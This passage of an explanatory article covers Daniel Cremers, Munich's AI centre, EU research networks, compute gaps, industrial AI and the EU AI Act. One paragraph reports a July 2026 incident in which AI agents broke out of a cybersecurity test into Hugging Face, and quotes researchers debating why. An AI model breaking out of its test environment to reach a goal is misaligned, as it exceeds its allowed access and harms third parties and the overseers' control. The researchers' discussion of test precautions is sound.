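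Spoken orders add another source of error. Anne Lauscher of the University of Hamburg told journalists in August 2026 that language models work less well for people who speak a dialect than for people who speak the standard language, and that safety training fails on requests unlike those in the training data (Science Media Center, *Große Sprachmodelle*, 2026). She was talking about general chatbots, and SE3 may have tested for both problems, but a frightened soldier's order over a bad radio link is not a typical request.

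The best-known reply comes from the American roboticist Ronald Arkin, who argued in *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems* (2010) that machines might one day obey the law of war better than soldiers do. A robot does not need to shoot first to protect itself, and it does not panic or take revenge. A more practical reply is that jamming cuts off remote-controlled drones, so an army that insists on a constant radio link may lose them. An accurate map could also help an operator notice a school next to the target.

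These replies support autonomous navigation better than autonomous targeting. A drone can find its own way through a jammed area to a target that a person has chosen. The hard case is when a bus stops beside the target after launch and the link is down, because only the software can then detect the change and break off the attack.

### Intelligence, free will and ethics

The available sources contain little about Cremers's views on the broader questions about AI. MCML does not report what he told Griesbauer about intelligence, free will or emotions. Writing about the 2024 TUM interview, MCML says his work aims at reliable, user-friendly systems while addressing ethical challenges, but it does not name any of these challenges. The closest thing to a comment on hype is a statement in TUM's article on SE3 that models like ChatGPT have only a limited understanding of spaces, but the words are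 the university's. Cremers does not appear to have spoken publicly about existential risk or responded to the open letters of 2023 or the calls in 2026 to slow AI development.

At the August briefing, Kristian Kersting of the Technical University of Darmstadt expected AI to help with routine tasks, as Cremers hopes it will, through simpler tax returns and pre-filled forms, for example. But Kersting added that the AI skill that helps a layperson to program can also produce malware. Lauscher was more specific about reliability than MCML's summary of Cremers's work. She told the Science Media Center that a model is safe only for a particular use, particular people and a particular time, because attacks keep changing.

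Kersting also explained the demand for world models, but he began with an old problem in AI, while Cremers starts from the three-dimensional world. Nobody can write down all the conditions under which a car will start, because the list keeps growing. A system that learns by acting in the real world does not need the list. Kersting warned that this calls for care, because the system makes its mistakes in our world.

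Free will came up indirectly in an argument about a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents broke out of a cybersecurity test and into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Jonas Geiping, a research group leader in Tübingen, said the models were motivated to solve their test tasks. Kersting objected that motivation implies an interest of one's own and some self-awareness, which nobody has shown in these systems. If a car in a crash test drove through the wall and hit a spectator, he said, people would ask about the safety precautions rather than marvel at the car's abilities. Geiping replied that the wording mattered little to him. Getting onto the internet was an intermediate goal that helped the agents finish the task, and saying so requires no claim about consciousness. Lauscher also distinguished autonomy, meaning acting alone with tools, from having a will. The two sides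 disagree less than it seems, since Kersting's demand for better precautions and Geiping's account of intermediate goals both support building stronger test environments.

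## How Europe can compete with American and Chinese laboratories

Cremers addressed Europe's chances most directly in the Everlast AI interview of May 2026. MCML reports that he outlined what Germany must do to stay competitive in the global AI race, but its notice does not include his recommendations. Of his two interviews from 2022, the one in the *Süddeutsche Zeitung* also covered MCML's growing role, according to MCML (2022), and the podcast discussed where core research in machine learning should happen. Since then, the leading language models have become too expensive for any university to train.

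Cremers's views on how universities and companies should divide the work are less well documented than his career. Public grants paid for much of his research, he founded SE3 with two researchers from his department, and private investors then put 30 million dollars into the company. He may not recommend the same route to a government, and that sum is far too little to train a leading language model.

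### The Munich Center for Machine Learning

TUM and LMU set up MCML in 2018. It is one of six national AI competence centres and has about 600 staff, according to Wikipedia's *Munich Center for Machine Learning*. The federal research ministry and the state of Bavaria fund it, and idw describes it as a permanent institution, so it does not depend on a single short-term grant. Cremers manages MCML with Bischl and Seidl of LMU and Daniel Rückert of TUM.

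The centre is also part of Bavaria's technology programme, under which the state has created more than 130 AI professorships and is building its own computing infrastructure. At the first Munich AI Day, science minister Markus Blume said that "the biggest risk with AI is not being there".

MCML produces a lot of research. In autumn 2026 it counted 63 papers at EMNLP, a leading conference on language processing, 32 at the medical imaging conference MICCAI and 30 at the European Conference on Computer Vision. Of these 125 papers, 36 were workshop papers. MCML also takes researchers to companies such as Rohde & Schwarz and MTU Aero Engines, co-organises a career fair, and pays for stays abroad. One doctoral student from LMU spent five months at Stanford in 2026. Papers and exchanges are signs of good research, but they do not measure how many of these researchers later work in Europe.

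### The European Laboratory for Artificial Intelligence

In November 2026 MCML became part of a much larger network, the European Laboratory for Artificial Intelligence (ELAI). The European Commission selected ELAI to pilot a distributed, virtual institute for frontier and fundamental AI research, in which researchers stay at their own institutions. One of the partners is ELLIS, an older network of European AI researchers. ELLIS's *Strengthening Europe's Leadership in AI through Research Excellence* puts ELAI at 17 sites and 33 institutions in 17 countries, with 16 associates and 7 supporters.

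ELAI's task probably follows a call for proposals on CORDIS, the EU's research database. The call describes an institute of the same kind, whose members have to work together on fundamental problems, attract researchers, encourage industrial projects and contribute to "moonshots". Applicants needed their own facilities and a significant number of AI research teams, which favoured established centres like MCML.

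The money probably comes from RAISE (Resource for AI Science in Europe), which the Commission launched in Copenhagen in November 2025. RAISE receives 107 million euros from the EU's research programme, according to CADE's *EU launches RAISE virtual institute to coordinate artificial-intelligence research*. It is unclear how much of that goes to ELAI. If its 33 institutions divided the whole sum equally, each would get about 3.2 million euros, not much more than the 2.5 million that came with Cremers's Leibniz Prize.

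Access to shared resources may be more valuable than the grant. RAISE will pool computing power, data, talent and research funding from member states and companies, according to the European Commission's *Commission launches Resource for AI Science in Europe*. In October 2026, Nvidia, Google DeepMind, Mistral and others promised contributions, which can include computing time and access to advanced models, as The Brussels Times' *EU initiative pushes AI tools for science but demands ethical research* (2026) reported. These contributions give researchers better tools, but those from American companies do little for technological sovereignty, another of the programme's aims.

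### Money, computing power and models

Public research centres are a small part of the competition. In October 2026, 59 European entrepreneurs, scientists and business leaders wrote to the EU's heads of government that Europe had far less capital and computing power than its competitors and was far less able to turn start-ups into large companies. Their open letter, The54's *Europe cannot sleep through the AI revolution* (2026), puts American companies' spending on AI infrastructure that year at hundreds of billions of dollars. Even at 200 billion, the lowest figure that fits, they would spend about 550 million dollars a day, and RAISE's 107 million euros would cover roughly five hours of that spending.

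This comparison exaggerates the gap in research, because much of the American infrastructure runs models for paying customers. Computing capacity is still very uneven. Researchers at Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that the United States had about 75% of the performance of the world's AI supercomputers and China 15%, leaving at most a tenth for everyone else. Their data covered only a tenth to a fifth of global capacity, so the shares are rough.

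Europe also has far fewer leading models. Stanford University's AI Index counted 40 notable models from American institutions in 2024, 15 from China and 3 from Europe. In *LEAPFROGGING OUR WAY TO EUROPEAN SOVEREIGNTY IN AI* (2025), the German innovation agency SPRIND wrote that the leading laboratories were almost exclusively in the United States and China, although Europe had world-class talent.

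Part of the problem is that European countries divide what they have. Kostanic (2026), in *Europe Has 35 National LLMs and None Are Competitive*, interviewed Piotr Sankowski, a signatory of the open letter, who blames national silos. A rule of thumb shows what splitting costs. Training a language model takes about

$$C \approx 6\,N D$$

arithmetic operations, where $N$ is the number of adjustable values, or parameters, and $D$ is the number of pieces of text. The best use of a training budget is usually to increase $N$ and $D$ together, so $C$ grows with the square of the model's size. If 35 countries each take an equal share of one budget, each can train a model about a sixth as large ($\sqrt{35} \approx 5.9$) on a sixth as much text. A small model may still be good enough for a national administration that mainly needs its own language and low running costs.

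Several projects of 2026 try to pool resources instead:

- In June the Commission chose EUROPA, a consortium led by the Italian company Domyn, to build an open-source model for all 24 official EU languages (European Commission's *Commission selects EUROPA consortium as the winner* (2026)). The plan is for more than 400 billion parameters, according to The Brussels Times' *EU unveils plan for multilingual AI dominance through open-source innovation*.
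- In July the EU invited bids for seven "gigafactories", very large computing centres for training AI (Euronews' *EU opens call for seven 'gigafactories' to train AI technologies* (2026)). The open letter puts the allocation at tens of billions of euros.
- On 2 December Germany, France and five other countries launched the European Future AI Initiative (EFAI), which combines public computing capacity with private investment in a new laboratory (Élysée's *L'Europe lance EFAI* (2026)). It has over a billion euros to begin with and should open in the second quarter of 2027, according to Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab*.

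EFAI's first billion would pay for about two days of American infrastructure spending at the rate above, but it is roughly ten times RAISE's budget, and one laboratory can spend it on a few large experiments. None of the three projects had produced a leading model by early December 2026.

### Is good research enough?

Sceptics can argue that Europe's research matters little without capital and computing power. Universities publish their results, so an American company can use a good idea from Munich within weeks and test it on far more chips. The researchers may also move to where the chips are. The signatories of the open letter complain that Europe educates many of the best minds in AI, who too often do their best work for foreign companies.

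Cremers's claim to have anticipated AlphaFold fits this argument, since DeepMind became famous with a far larger network than his team's. But the academic group in Chicago also trained a much larger network than his team's in 2016, so public research groups could still train large networks at the time. DeepMind's 2020 system also needed a new design, and money alone was not enough to produce one.

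Kersting disputes that the laboratory with the largest budget must win. In Plattform Lernende Systeme's *AI in Europe* he cites DeepSeek, the Chinese company whose cheap and capable models surprised the industry in early 2025, as evidence that the contest is still open. He wants Europe to invest in methods that use computing power sparingly. One is the mixture of experts, in which only part of a network runs for each piece of text. Another is to use more computation on hard questions than on easy ones. He also favours combining neural networks with logical rules.

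DeepSeek is a doubtful example for a university to follow, since it had a wealthy hedge fund behind it and thousands of Nvidia chips. Efficient methods also help whoever has the most hardware. If an American company has ten times as many chips as a European group, and the group finds a way to get the same result with half the computation, the company's advantage falls from tenfold to fivefold. Once the group publishes, the company can adopt the method and regain its tenfold lead. Europe gains more where a certain level of performance is good enough, because more efficient training then brings that level within reach.

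The signatories of the open letter want both research centres and capital, including flagship AI institutions with guaranteed access to computing power and lasting funding from the EU and its member states. They name the ELLIS institutes as a model but also ask for "elite centers of gravity", which ELAI may not provide. Spreading work over 33 institutions lets people collaborate without moving and includes smaller countries, but it does not by itself put enough chips, engineers and money in one place for a very large training run. Katharina Morik of TU Dortmund is more hopeful about networks, arguing in *AI in Europe* that Europe could position itself well between the United States and China if it expanded its network of AI centres and invested in people and computers.

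SPRIND has chosen a third approach, which is to back small teams with unusual ideas. In July 2026 it selected ten, three of them in Germany, to spend two years on foundations for the next generation of AI (SPRIND's *TEN TEAMS SELECTED FOR NEXT FRONTIER AI* (2026)). If the next advance comes from a new kind of model, as Cremers expects, such teams have a better chance than they would in a contest to build the largest language model. Any team whose idea works will still need much more money.

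### Robotics and industrial AI

Europe may have a better chance of competing in industrial AI than in chatbots. Kersting told Lüber (2025), in *We are at the very forefront of research*, that Europe's strength lies in concrete applications of AI in business. Anyone who can collect text from the internet can use it to train a language model, but measurements from a machine tool or a car plant belong to the company that runs it. In *AI in Europe*, Marius Lindauer of Leibniz University Hannover says that Germany has more data and expertise in medicine and industry than the United States and China.

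World models would make this advantage more valuable, because they need records of how real objects respond to actions. MLex's *EU frontier AI lab initiative will focus on agentic AI, reinforced learning* lists physical AI and world models among the first priorities of the planned European laboratory, which appears to be EFAI under an earlier name. Matthias Niessner, a colleague of Cremers at MCML, explained in a podcast how such models could become the "brains" of robots and why more start-ups are growing out of research in Europe (MCML's *Matthias Niessner Featured in Handelsblatt Disrupt Podcast* (2026)).

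RobCo, a Munich company that makes robots for industrial manufacturing, is one example. Three former TUM robotics students founded it in 2020, and in October 2026 it became the university's 24th "unicorn", a start-up valued at a billion dollars or more. Krempl (2026) reported in September, in *Europe's billion-euro offensive*, that nineteen EU countries also plan to put more than ten billion euros into industrial AI.

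Factory data is hard to turn into training sets, however, because competing manufacturers are reluctant to share it and each records it in a different format. Morik says German companies still hesitate to use AI commercially, even though she considers their data a treasure trove. Lindauer cites low investment, risk aversion and bureaucracy as further German weaknesses.

It is harder to say who would earn the money. If every type of machine needs its own model, a manufacturer with thirty years of measurements is in a strong position. If one general model can run almost any robot after a little extra training, most of the profit could go to the company that trained it, and European manufacturers would become its customers. American laboratories are competing in robotics too, and Google is already developing Genie as a simulator for robots. RobCo and SE3 show that Munich's universities can produce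 companies that attract investors, but an American firm, Accel, led SE3's latest funding round. The open letter identifies this search for American capital as a European weakness.

### The EU AI Act

The same letter asks for simpler rules. The EU AI Act, which came into force in August 2024, sets duties according to risk. It bans a few practices, such as social scoring. Providers of "high-risk" systems must manage risks, check their data, keep records and allow for human oversight. Ruth Janal of the University of Bayreuth explains in *AI in Europe* that the high-risk category depends mainly on the area of use, such as education, employment or credit scoring, rather than on the technology.

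Providers of general-purpose models have separate duties. They must document each model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. If training took more than $10^{25}$ operations, the Act presumes that the model poses a "systemic risk", and the provider must also test for serious dangers, reduce them and report incidents.

The duties start in stages. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing some of them as part of a package called the Digital Omnibus.

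| Duties | Start date in the 2024 Act | Latest start date in the 2025 proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Bans on certain practices | February 2025 | No change |
| General-purpose models | August 2025 | No change |
| High-risk uses such as hiring and credit scoring | August 2026 | December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in products such as medical devices | August 2027 | August 2028 |

In October 2026 the open letter's signatories called the first Digital Omnibus "a welcome start", which suggests that at least part of the package had passed by then. Companies with high-risk systems need the final amendments to know their deadlines. The duties for general-purpose models already apply, and since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine providers who break them. Germany missed the deadline of 2 August 2025 for naming the authorities responsible for enforcement because its government had collapsed, according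 to Science Media Center's *KI-Regulierung und deutsche Umsetzung des AI Act*.

Cremers has made no known public statement about the Act. Much of his work falls outside it, because the law exempts systems developed solely for scientific research and systems used exclusively for defence. SE3's software for armed forces would fall under the defence exemption, but a civilian version would not. The EU has a separate approval law for self-driving cars, and must take the Act's high-risk requirements into account when it adds detailed AI rules under that law.

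Philipp Hacker, a law professor at the European University Viadrina, and Björn Ommer set out the arguments over the AI Act at a briefing in January 2024, shortly before its adoption (Science Media Center's *Endspurt beim AI Act* (2024)). Hacker thought Europe was better off with the text than without it. He considered the rules for general-purpose models narrow and fairly proportionate, and welcomed the minimum limits on facial recognition, though he wanted stronger ones. His main economic objection was that the Act added a second layer of rules for medical devices, banking and insurance, which already had detailed ones, without coordinating the two. He expected the costs to burden small and medium-sized companies with high-risk products most. He said start-ups that build very large models could bear the costs because developing such a model is expensive anyway.

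Hacker had been more critical seven months earlier, when he and more than 150 others, mostly business leaders, signed an open letter against the European Parliament's draft. In *Künstliche Intelligenz* (2023), they warned that strictly regulating general-purpose models regardless of their use would drive innovative companies and investors out of Europe. They wanted the law to set only general principles and leave the details to a body of experts that could adapt quickly.

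Ommer welcomed the Act's shift from labeling algorithms "good" or "bad" to considering areas of use, since the same generative model can serve both wanted and unwanted purposes, but he complained that the Act was vague. Large companies could afford to deal with unclear rules, he said, while small ones might find the risk too great, so the Act could become a moat that protects the companies already ahead. He was not yet willing to say that it would harm European research and business.

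He also saw a conflict over open-source models. The Act relieves their providers of some duties because open models are transparent, but not if a model counts as a systemic risk. EUROPA, the EU's own open model, could lose this relief and have to meet the Act's strictest duties for general-purpose models. By the rule of thumb above, a model with 400 billion parameters reaches the threshold of $10^{25}$ operations after about 4.2 trillion pieces of text, and Meta trained its similarly large Llama 3.1 on about 15 trillion. If EUROPA uses a mixture of experts, it might stay below the threshold because only the parameters active for each piece of text count.

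Janal points out that American and Chinese developers must also comply with the Act if they want to sell in the EU, and that a single law spares companies 27 different national ones. Foreign developers can, however, launch a product at home first and deal with the EU later, while a European start-up usually begins in its home market. Corina Apachiţe of the car supplier AUMOVIO expects extra documentation to make products more expensive, but thinks companies that comply early can win customers' trust.

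The Act cannot explain most of Europe's lag in leading models. In 2024, the year before the duties for such models began, American institutions produced 40 notable models and European ones produced 3. Some investors may have stayed away because they expected the law, as the signatories of 2023 had warned, but the shortage of capital and chips would have held European laboratories back even without the Act.
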